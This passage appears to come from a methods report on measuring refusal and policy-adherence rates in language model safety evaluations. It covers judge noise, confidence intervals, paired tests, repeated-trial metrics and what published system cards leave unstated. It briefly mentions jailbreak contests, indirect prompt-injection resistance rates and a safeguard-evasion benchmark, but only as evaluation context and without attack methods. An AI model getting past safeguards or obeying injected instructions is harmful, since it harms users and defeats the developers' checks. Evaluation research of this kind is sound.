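Judge noise is another likely reason. Larsen set no temperature for the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0 even when the tested model was decoding greedily. To gauge the effect, Larsen looked at prompts where all five greedy responses were identical, character for character. If the verdict changed among a prompt's five responses, the change must have come from the judge.

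| At temperature 0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five identical responses | 643 | 154 |
| Of these, prompts with mixed labels | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (5.8%) |
| Flips among all 876 prompts | About 45 | 81 |

The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips. If it was equally inconsistent on the remaining prompts, it could have caused about 50 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of 45, but this could be too low. Identical responses may be mostly short stock refusals, which are easy to label, and the judge may label longer answers less consistently.

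The scoring errors in the two studies have different causes. A scorer that searches for phrases always gives the same text the same label, but it can mislabel responses with new wording. A language model sampled at temperature 1 can give the same text two different labels. Manual review would catch both problems. It would probably reduce Larsen's flips at temperature 0, but there is no good reason to assume they would shrink as much as Kadadekar's.

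### The judge's own temperature

It is easy to forget to set the judge's temperature, because the evaluation still runs normally. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found this problem in aisev, which Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2026) describes as an open-source tool for companies that develop or operate AI systems. The tool called its judge without a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdict on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time, which is close to chance for a pass-or-fail verdict.

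Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts flip less between runs but didn't stop them from flipping. The verdicts on one or two of seven items still flipped, even when the judge could choose only its top-scoring token. Tamba picked items near the pass mark, so the result doesn't show how many verdicts would flip in an ordinary test.

Other studies also find that judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) repeated each judgment ten times. When Gemma 3 27B graded single answers directly, its consistency fell from 0.98 at a temperature of 0.01 to 0.87 at 1 and 0.74 at 3. Asking it to reason first made it less consistent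 at every temperature.

Over the same range, Gemma's agreement with human graders hardly changed, going from 0.51 to 0.49. A low temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. These judges were rating the quality of answers, which is often less clear-cut than detecting refusals, so the exact figures may not apply to detecting refusals.

Some newer models can't run at a low temperature. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models graded 23 students' work five times. With GPT-4.1, which accepts temperature 0, 65% of students received the same total every time. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, 13% did. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. Tamba notes that someone who replaces an old judge model with a Claude model whose sampling settings are fixed also can't lower the temperature to reduce run-to-run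 variation.

An evaluator can measure judge noise by sending a few hundred saved responses to the judge twice. The texts are the same both times, so every disagreement comes from the judge. If the judge's two verdicts differ on 4% of the texts, and two complete runs of the test differ on 6% of prompts, then most of the apparent instability comes from the judge, and changing the tested model's temperature would not remove that part.

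If the judge's temperature can be set, the evaluator should set it to 0 explicitly, as Xie and colleagues did for *SORRY-Bench*. If it can't, taking the majority of three or five verdicts on each response reduces the noise. For a judge with downloadable weights, batch-invariant kernels can remove the remaining noise.

### Why the average stays steady

Larsen's flip rates may seem to conflict with the results of *SORRY-Bench*. Xie and colleagues repeated that test three times on 26 open-weight models and concluded that random sampling caused no significant variation in refusals. Each model's harmful compliance rate had a small standard deviation across runs.

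Both results can be true because independent flips largely cancel. If a prompt has a probability $\pi$ of compliance, two runs disagree on it with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Let $D$ be the share of prompts on which two runs disagree. If the prompts vary independently, the standard deviation of the rate across repeated runs of an $n$-prompt test is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2n}}$$

At *SORRY-Bench*'s temperature of 0.7, Larsen's figures for Llama imply that two runs disagree on about 9% of prompts. Across the benchmark's 440 prompts, about 38 labels would change, roughly 19 in each direction. The formula gives the overall rate a standard deviation of only 1.0 percentage point, so an evaluator would have to compare responses to individual prompts to see how many labels changed.

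*Benchmark Factory* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of AI agents. Up to a sixth of the judge's verdicts changed in repeated runs, but very little of the variation in scores came from repetition. Switching to a judge from another developer raised the scores by about 11.5 points without changing the agents' ranking. Repeating a test with one judge can't reveal this kind of error, because the judge makes it every time.

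Results from small tests vary more between runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured the difference in refusal rate between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Rerunning a condition changed that difference by 1 to 6 points. If 4% of prompts switched between refusal and non-refusal from one run to the next, independently of each other, the difference would typically change by about 3 points, so changes of this size are not surprising.

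The cancellation also depends on flips going in both directions. Across the 15 models Kadadekar tested, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards compliance. That test was too small to detect a change of less than 4.7 percentage points in the overall rate, and the flips did not produce a detectable change. Evaluators should still count flips in each direction, because a consistent imbalance could come from a real change in the software.

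### Are three responses per prompt enough?

Larsen recommends collecting several responses per prompt and bases the number on how often a small sample has the same majority label as the full set. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three responses matched it 95.1% of the time, and that of ten matched it 97.8% of the time. Because most tests use only one temperature, Larsen also compared small samples with the five responses at each temperature.

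| Temperature | 1 response per prompt | 3 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen's revised advice is to use one response with greedy decoding, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. This is more sensible than a flat rule of three, but the percentages make small samples look more reliable than they are. The three responses are among the five that determine the "correct" label, so the overlap inflates the agreement. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time and complies otherwise. The majority of three responses would match the majority of all five 87% of the time, but would match the true long-run majority only 78% of the time.

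The number of responses a prompt needs depends mainly on how evenly its labels split. The next table shows the chance that the majority label among the sampled responses is also the one the model gives more often in the long run.

| Share of responses with the usual label | 1 response | 3 responses | 5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
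| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% |

Three responses are enough to choose a majority label for a prompt that the model clearly tends to refuse or to answer, but they barely help when the split is close to even. A majority label isn't very informative for such a prompt, and it is better to report that the model refuses about half the time.

One response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate, and its errors mostly cancel across prompts. Evaluators who want only that average therefore don't need the right majority label for every prompt. Majority labels can distort the average, since a prompt with 30% compliance will usually count as zero. Three responses per prompt are useful for estimating how much a model's compliance varies on the same prompt, but finding rare failures can take hundreds.

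### The margin of error on one rate

Run-to-run noise is only part of the uncertainty in a published rate. The prompts are a sample too, and another set of similar prompts would have given a different result. With one response to each of $n$ independently chosen prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval for a rate $R$ covers both sources:

$$R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

If a model refuses 15 of 300 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 7.5%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for rates near zero, runs from 3.1% to 8.1%. A second model that refused 7% of the same prompts might not really be more cautious.

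Collecting more responses to the same prompts narrows the interval only a little, because it reduces the noise in the responses but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With $K$ responses per prompt, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{D}{2K}\right)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true refusal probabilities between prompts. Suppose two runs of the 300-prompt test disagree on 4% of prompts.

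| Design | Responses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one response each | 300 | ±2.5 points |
| 300 prompts, three responses each | 900 | ±2.1 points |
| 900 prompts, one response each | 900 | ±1.4 points |

Treating the 900 responses in the second row as independent results would give ±1.4 points, which is too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for these calculations, cites evidence that the correct standard error can be more than three times one that assumes independence. The simplest fix is to average the responses to each prompt, then calculate the standard error across those averages. Groups of near-identical prompts, such as paraphrases of one request, need the same treatment.

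Lowering the temperature would also reduce the noise, but the measured rate would no longer describe a product that samples at a higher temperature. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

### Comparing two settings on the same prompts

An evaluator comparing two settings can remove much of the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts by using the same prompts in both runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that paired analysis, which compares results prompt by prompt, can be several times more powerful than comparing two averages.

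Suppose a model fulfils 15 of 300 harmful requests at temperature 0 and 27 at temperature 1, a rise from 5% to 9%. Treated as two separate samples, these results give a difference of 4 points with a margin of about 4.1, so chance could just about explain it. A paired analysis looks only at the prompts whose label changed. If $b$ prompts changed from refusal to compliance and $c$ changed the other way, the difference and its margin are

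$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same rise from 15 to 27 could come from few changed labels or many.

| Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal | Rise in harmful compliance | McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 1.4 to 6.6 points | p = 0.004 |
| 26 | 14 | −0.1 to 8.1 points | p = 0.08 |

McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each changed label were equally likely to go either way. The evidence for a real effect is strong in the first row. In the second, pairing does not help because so many labels changed in both directions. With several responses per prompt, the evaluator can subtract one setting's average rate from the other's for each prompt and calculate the interval from those differences.

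Zhang and colleagues used the test to compare two models on 100 disguised harmful requests. The models' verdicts differed on only seven prompts, but all seven differences went the same way. That would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time, so even a gap this small can be statistically significant.

Unless a paper publishes a label for every prompt, readers can't do the paired calculation and have to use the wider, unpaired interval. For Vicuna, Xie and colleagues reported harmful compliance rates of 37% with greedy decoding and 32% at temperature 0.7. The unpaired interval for the effect of sampling runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 1 point, so the result is compatible with no effect or with a fairly large one.

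McNemar's test detects a change in the average, but not a change that pushes some prompts towards refusal and others towards compliance. To look for that, the evaluator needs to run one of the settings twice. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model. In the earlier example with 440 prompts, 30 changed from refusal to compliance between the greedy run and the product's settings, and 26 changed back. McNemar's test gives p = 0.69, which shows no sign of a shift in the average. If two runs at the product's settings also disagreed on about 50 prompts, the 56 changes would be ordinary noise. If they disagreed on only 10, the switch from greedy decoding would be affecting individual prompts.

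The control run also helps to plan the size of the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,D}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $D$ is now the share of labels that differ between the two settings. The control run gives a first guess at $D$, though the setting itself may add more changes. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 600 prompts if 3% of labels change and about 2,000 if 10% do. A 300-prompt test that finds no significant difference therefore can't establish that a setting has no effect. To support that claim, the evaluator should decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, such as 2 points either way, and check that the whole interval lies within it.

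## Measuring adherence to instructions and policies

The decoding settings that change refusal rates also change adherence rates, though often in a different way. An assistant may have to follow ten rules for a whole conversation. A single response can break one of them while following the rest, and a model that usually follows a rule can still be unlikely to follow it every time.

### Programs, conversations and judges

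The simplest adherence tests use rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase. IFEval (Zhou and colleagues) has 541 prompts with 834 such instructions. The checking program adds no random error, but it can repeat the same mistake on every run. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a prompt that required at least four "#" characters, although its checker could count only letters. Another prompt told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas.

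Rules in a system prompt have to hold whatever the user says next. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in prompts that people had written for custom assistants. In one of their tests, the system prompt limits the assistant to writing sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o followed the rule, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

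Written policies often need a judge, because no program can reliably decide whether a response hints at something forbidden. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) puts a custom policy in the system prompt and has a judge score each response from 1 (full adherence) to 5 (explicit violation). It tests 1,100 rules. Its main measure, the "attack success rate", is the share of responses that breach the policy, or 100% minus the adherence rate.

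Some policies come from the model's own developer, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' published specifications, using a model from the same developer as the judge. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. The specifications differ, so Google's lower score could come from a stricter or vaguer specification, or from models that follow it less closely.

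### One slip in 500 tokens

The first few tokens of a response often determine whether a model refuses, but a rule against capital letters applies to every token, so each one is another chance for the model to break it.

Suppose that at every position the model chooses between a token that keeps the rule and one that breaks it, and scores the first 9 points higher. At temperature $T$, the chance of a slip at one position is

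$$s(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{9/T}}$$

and the chance that a 500-token response breaks the rule somewhere is $1-(1-s)^{500}$.

| Temperature | Chance of a slip per token | Chance that the response breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.012% | 6% |
| 1.25 | 0.07% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 0.25% | 71% |

A top-p of 0.95 would remove all of these slips, because the token that follows the rule always has more than 95% of the probability. Top-p could therefore matter more for such rules than for refusals.

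Greedy decoding would never break the rule in this example, but it breaks a rule whenever the most probable token does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a particular word and collected 40,000 samples. The fitted violation rate rose from about 5% for words that were very unlikely without the rule to 45% for words that were almost certain without it. A forbidden-word test can therefore be easy or hard depending on which words it forbids.

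Some experiments fit the idea that slips accumulate. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Phi-4 had to convert nested expressions into another form and back. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on expressions with five levels of nesting fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on those with two levels stayed between 53% and 63%.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, measured how sampling settings affect IFEval accuracy, using a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to make the text more varied lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Their own sampling method lowered it by at most 1.7 points at settings that gave most of the same variety. They were promoting that method as an alternative to temperature, so an independent repeat would be useful.

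Format adherence can also improve at a higher temperature. *StepBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, when asked to put steps in order, gave 440 unparseable answers at temperature 0 and only 57 at temperature 1. The share of exactly correct orders barely changed, from 58.7% to 59.4%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in format adherence.

Two tests also gave conflicting results. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) found that Llama 2 7B's average pass rate fell by 12.4% between temperatures 0 and 0.9, while *FollowBench* (2023) found that four models followed instructions best at intermediate temperatures.

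The evidence on temperature is more limited for adherence than for refusals. Howard and colleagues tested refusals in seven models under one protocol, at temperatures up to 2, whereas most of these adherence results come from a single model and each uses a different task. These results justify testing at the temperature the product uses, but they don't support a general correction from one temperature to another.

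### Length limits and system prompts that break rules

An output limit can make an instruction impossible to follow. A typical IFEval prompt requires a blog post of at least 400 words, but a 512-token limit allows only about 384 words. A limit can also cut off a required postscript, or the closing bracket of a JSON object, which makes the JSON invalid.

The same limit can improve the score on other rules. A response that stops early is more likely to stay under a maximum length and has fewer chances to include a forbidden word. An empty response would pass a rule against commas, so the checker should fail empty responses before it applies the rules. These opposite effects may cancel in the average, but results for each type of rule can reveal them.

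Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found that a limit on output length distorted a test of whether models remembered rules. Seven models developed research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm rules each, such as a budget. Between turns, Kruthof asked them to restate the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured accuracy was only 81.2%, but 166 of its 228 final restatements had reached the output limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy was 100%.

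Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were limited to 4,096 tokens from the start, and 221 of its 304 runs reached that limit at least once. Adherence didn't differ detectably between final proposals that reached the limit and those that didn't. In a rerun with a higher limit, the share of runs that broke a rule was 9.2 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval, from 27.2 points lower to 7.7 points higher, is too wide to show that the original limit was harmless.

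An added system prompt can conflict with the rule under test. If an app's system prompt requires asterisks for formatting and the test forbids them, the model has to disobey one of the two instructions. The test would then measure which instruction takes priority, not whether the model can avoid asterisks.

A system prompt can affect adherence even without an obvious conflict. Dong and colleagues tried six system prompts while keeping the rules in the user's message. The model's default system prompt usually gave the best results. Some persona prompts lowered the share of IFEval items on which the model handled ten related prompts correctly, by up to 8.2%. One persona hurt Qwen3 8B considerably but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt that encouraged the models to follow instructions didn't help.

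Adherence can also depend on where the rule appears. Mu and colleagues moved IFEval's rules from the user's message into the system prompt and found that models good at following them in one place weren't always good in the other. For Qwen2.5, this move also removes Alibaba's default system prompt, because the evaluator's prompt replaces it. Adding the default text above the rules would separate the two effects.

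### IFEval scores under different settings

Researchers run IFEval's 541 prompts under different conditions. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, kept each model's default system prompt and left reasoning on where the model supported it. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, a limit of 6,144 tokens and four responses per prompt, with reasoning off. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) ran the full set once per training method with a limit of 2,048 tokens. It reports a gain of 2.22 points for its new method, equivalent to only 12 prompts.

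Developers' published scores are more alike in how they count successes. According to Dong and colleagues, the scores for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 all use prompt-level rather than instruction-level accuracy. Two scores with the same label can still come from different conditions, because the metric doesn't specify the temperature, the output limit or whether the model reasons first.

### Keeping a rule on every trial

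If a model follows a rule with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent trials, it follows the rule every time with probability $p^k$. At 90% per trial, the chance of following it in all of eight trials is only 43%. A shop whose assistant handles eight refund requests a day with that 90% rate would have at least one violation on most days.

This is the opposite of an attack success rate, where one success among many attempts is enough. For a test with $n$ prompts, the all-trials success rate is

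$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(\varphi)^k$$

where $\pi_i$ is now the chance that a response to prompt $i$ keeps the rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the measure, usually written pass^k, to τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent.

As with the attack success rate, two models with the same average can differ on this rate. A model with a 90% chance of success on every prompt scores 43% when all eight trials must succeed, while one that always succeeds on nine prompts in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 90%. The second model's failures are confined to certain prompts, so the developer can locate the fault and perhaps fix it.

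Raising the observed share of successes to the power $k$ gives too high an estimate on average. If $c$ of $m$ trials on a prompt succeed, the unbiased estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

With 9 successes in 10 trials and $k = 8$, this gives 20% instead of 43%. With 90 successes in 100 trials it gives 42%, so the correction matters most when there are few trials. The evaluator should average these estimates over the prompts. Each trial must also start from the same state, so if an agent cancels a booking on its first trial, the second trial needs a fresh copy of the database.

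The probabilities of following each rule in a response multiply in the same way. If a model follows each of ten rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all ten in about 90% of responses. The chance that it follows all ten in every one of eight trials is 45%.

Real rules can interfere with each other, for example when a word limit leaves no room for a required disclaimer. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, and the pass rates of all five models they tested approached zero as the number of rules grew. If a pass required following all 20 rules, 86% adherence to each would be enough to lower the pass rate to 5%. Evaluators therefore need results for individual rules to distinguish widespread failure from occasional slips.

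A test needs enough prompts at each number of rules to measure how adherence declines as rules are added. Earlier tests sometimes had few prompts for particular counts, so *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) introduces ManyIFEval, which balances the number of prompts across counts.

Temperature can lower the all-trials rate without changing the average. If one prompt in the earlier pair leans 3 points towards keeping a rule and the other leans 3 points towards breaking it, the average adherence rate is 50% at every temperature. The rate of keeping the rule in all ten trials, however, falls from 50% with greedy decoding to 31% at temperature 1 and 7% at temperature 2.

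### Repeated trials on IFEval and business tasks

For each IFEval prompt, Dong and colleagues compared one greedy response with ten responses sampled at temperature 1. They also tested each model on groups of ten related prompts, which reworded the original, added an instruction or changed a detail such as the word count. A model passed a group only if it satisfied all ten prompts.

| Model | One greedy response | All ten samples at T = 1 | All ten related prompts |
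|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Llama's failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every prompt had been equally hard, a 92.1% success rate would have meant passing all ten trials on only 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 85.6%. The drop from the first column to the second combines the effects of changing the temperature and changing the number of trials. The average of the ten samples would separate them. Small changes to the prompt lowered the score more than repetition did.

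Agents doing business tasks have more opportunities to fail. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 tasks such as refunds and insurance claims, with written policies of up to 3,684 words. A simulated user talked to the agent, and a program then checked the final state of the company's records. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success per trial | Success on all 20 trials |
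|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on the average but by 30 points on the all-trials measure. Qwen3.8 completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, so it would look far better to someone who needed one success and could discard the failures than to a business that needed consistent service.

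These figures measure more than adherence. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures were mainly errors in using tools, such as not recovering from an unsuccessful lookup. An agent that never finds the customer's record fails the task but may not have broken any policy. To measure adherence alone, an evaluator would need to label policy violations separately, including those in tasks that otherwise succeeded.

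In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a model to check each τ-bench conversation for four types of violation, such as changing a booking without authorisation or skipping an identity check. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem, and the newest models had markedly fewer violations.

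They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and results still varied between runs. They warn that testing at temperature 0 may overestimate reliability if a product needs a higher temperature to work well. For example, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of programming tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

### Longer conversations and stricter judges

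Success rates often fall over a conversation, so multiplying one rate over many turns, as if it were constant, can overstate adherence. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on even a single instruction dropped by more than 11% as conversations grew longer. An adherence rate from single-turn prompts is therefore a poor guide to long conversations.

The user's messages also affect adherence. In Kruthof's six-turn test, messages such as "Make it more novel" lowered adherence more than a plain "Continue". The models could still restate the rules almost perfectly when asked, so they hadn't forgotten them. The simulated user's script is therefore part of the test conditions, like the system prompt.

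The choice of judge had a large effect on the results of the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored GPT-5.4 as breaking or stretching a rule in 7.9% of the runs under pressure, while GPT-5.4, judging its own proposals, did so in 42.1%. The gap is large partly because most runs scored 3 or 4 out of 4, and anything below 4 counted as a failure. Both judges scored adherence lower under pressure, so the comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than either rate.

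When a policy is unclear, the judge's verdicts can vary even at a low temperature. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) repeated rule-based judgments of 100 cases 1,000 times at each of four temperatures. Even at 0.1, 23% of the cases were highly unstable, and the same cases tended to be unstable at every temperature. The study attributes most of this instability to ambiguity in the rules. An evaluator who finds such cases should ask the policy's owner what the rule means before counting either verdict as a violation.

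## Reporting the settings and comparing published rates

Readers can compare two published rates only if they know how each evaluator ran the test. Publishing those details takes little effort because most are already in the test script. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models with attacks, published the configuration for its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* in a few lines. The configuration specifies the model, turns reasoning off and limits each response to 2,048 tokens. It doesn't set a temperature, so the test ran at a default value, but readers can't tell whether that default came from OpenAI or from Promptfoo's software.

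### A minimum record

The table lists the items a reader needs, with entries for an invented test in which a company measured harmful compliance in its support assistant.

| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and endpoint | Example-8B, revision 4f2a91c, on the company's servers, no safety classifier, December 1, 2026 | One name can cover several versions and sets of safeguards |
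| Temperature | 0.7, set in the request | It changes how often the model departs from its usual response |
| Top-p and top-k | 0.95; top-k off | They can rule out an unusual opening altogether |
| Reasoning setting | On, with no separate token budget | Turning it off can change the outcome for many prompts |
| System prompt | The product's prompt of October 3, in full | Its wording can reverse a ranking |
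| Chat template | The model's own, from the same revision | Some models refuse less without it |
| Output limit and share cut off | 8,192 tokens; 9 of 2,200 responses (0.4%) | The share limits how far the missing text could move the rate |
| Responses per prompt | 5 to each of 440 prompts | More attempts find more failures |
| How responses are combined | Average for each prompt, then over all prompts | Counting prompts with at least one failure gives a higher rate |
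| Judge and its settings | Judge-7B, revision 08c7d1e, temperature 0, instructions in full; partial help counts as compliance | Judges disagree about mixed responses and make different mistakes |
| Serving software | vLLM, commit 7c1e0b2, batch-invariant mode, 16-bit weights | Batching and precision can change even greedy responses |

If the judge labelled 136 of the 2,200 responses as compliance, one sentence could report the result: "At temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, with reasoning on and the product's system prompt, the model fulfilled 6.2% of harmful requests (95% interval 4.3% to 8.1%; 0.4% of responses cut off)." The full record can go in an appendix, with the label for every response. Other evaluators can then compare their results prompt by prompt, even if the company withholds the harmful text.

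An entry for a default setting should include the value and the date, as in "default, 1.0 on December 1, 2026", because a provider can change its defaults. If the provider doesn't publish the value, the entry should be "default, value unknown". If the provider rejects or ignores the setting, the entry should be "not adjustable".

### Why a name or a number isn't enough

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Luna dated October 29, 2026, and an October update covering GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The name "GPT-6 Luna" alone therefore doesn't identify which version an evaluator tested.

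Even the exact weights may not identify the system tested. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. With OpenAI's biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout testing. The refusal rate of "GPT-6.2 Astra" on this benchmark could therefore have been very low or 100%, depending on the variant. OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after finding that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

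An evaluator who reports "no system prompt" could be wrong without knowing it, because the provider may add one. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's API adds a fixed system prompt prefix containing a reminder of xAI's safety policy. The accurate entry for that model is "none sent; provider's prefix present".

Published results don't always cover the reasoning setting that a customer uses. ChatGPT offered GPT-5 in a "pro" setting that used extra computation for parallel reasoning. OpenAI treated the safety results for ordinary thinking as a proxy for this setting, which may well be a good approximation, but it didn't rerun the tests in the pro setting itself.

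Evaluations that share a benchmark's name can also differ in method. For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used its own filtered version of StrongREJECT and traced some of the errors to its grader. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT requests with their own judge, so the shared name doesn't make the two sets of results comparable.

The way an evaluator combines responses can change a rate nearly tenfold. Gray Swan's Arena hosts public contests in which people compete to break models' safeguards. Gray Swan counts each user message as one attempt and reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

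Adherence rates have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% success rate against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. That rate is an average over single queries. If a task contained 50 such queries and their outcomes were independent, the agent would resist all of them only 90% of the time.

### What recent reports disclose

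In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tried to make safety results comparable by running the same five benchmarks on 24 prominent models. Developers and benchmark authors had published current *HarmBench* results for only 3 of those models and current *XSTest* results for only 5. Kaiyom and colleagues also criticised the UK's AI Safety Institute for publishing results on five models without giving their names, which are the first item in the record.

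The table compares their introduction with the home page of Gray Swan's tracker and two system cards from September 2026. It covers the section on harmful requests in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and the sections on safe completions and jailbreaks in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. "Not stated" means the setting is missing from the parts compared, though it may appear elsewhere. Gray Swan, for example, has a separate methodology page. "Default" means the text omits the value but the provider's documentation supplies it.

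| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gray Swan | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Final snapshot | Model name | Model name and date | Dated names for some models |
| Endpoint and safeguards | API and claude.ai, without extra production safeguards | No system-level safeguards in the main tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Default | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
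| Reasoning setting | Thinking on; effort not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| System prompt | None on the API; near-final product prompt on claude.ai | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chat template | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Output limit and share cut off | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Responses per prompt | Not stated for single requests | Not stated for single requests | Not stated | Not stated |
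| How responses are combined | Share of harmless responses | Share of safe responses; worst case over several attacks | Chance of a break in one attempt | A score for each benchmark |
| Judge | Criteria given, judge not named | Criteria given, judge not named | Not stated | A language model |
| Serving software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic does not report the temperature it used to test Fable 5.1, but its API accepts only the default of 1.0 for that model. A reader can infer that the tests used 1.0 if Anthropic ran them through the same API that customers use. For GPT-6 Astra, a reader would need a record of OpenAI's defaults on the day of the test.

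Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their safeguards clearly, but readers have to check whether they were on for each test. Anthropic explains in the introduction to its Opus 5 card that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, and the harmful-request tests ran without them. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without system-level safeguards but kept its protections for teenagers on when it tested responses to users under 18.

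Omitting the number of responses is more serious. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API has a margin of ±0.73 points, and Opus 5's has ±0.16. If Anthropic used the usual formula for both margins, Opus 5's rate is based on about 15 times as many independent responses. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0% on the API has no margin. Zero refusals in 300 responses would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%, and zero in 30,000 with a true rate of up to 0.01%. Without the number of responses, a reader can't tell which limit is closer.

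Anthropic gives more detail for some other tests in the same card. In a test of its cyber safeguards, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model, with eight runs per model. A new test on influence operations used 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Reporting similar counts for single requests would add one line to the card.

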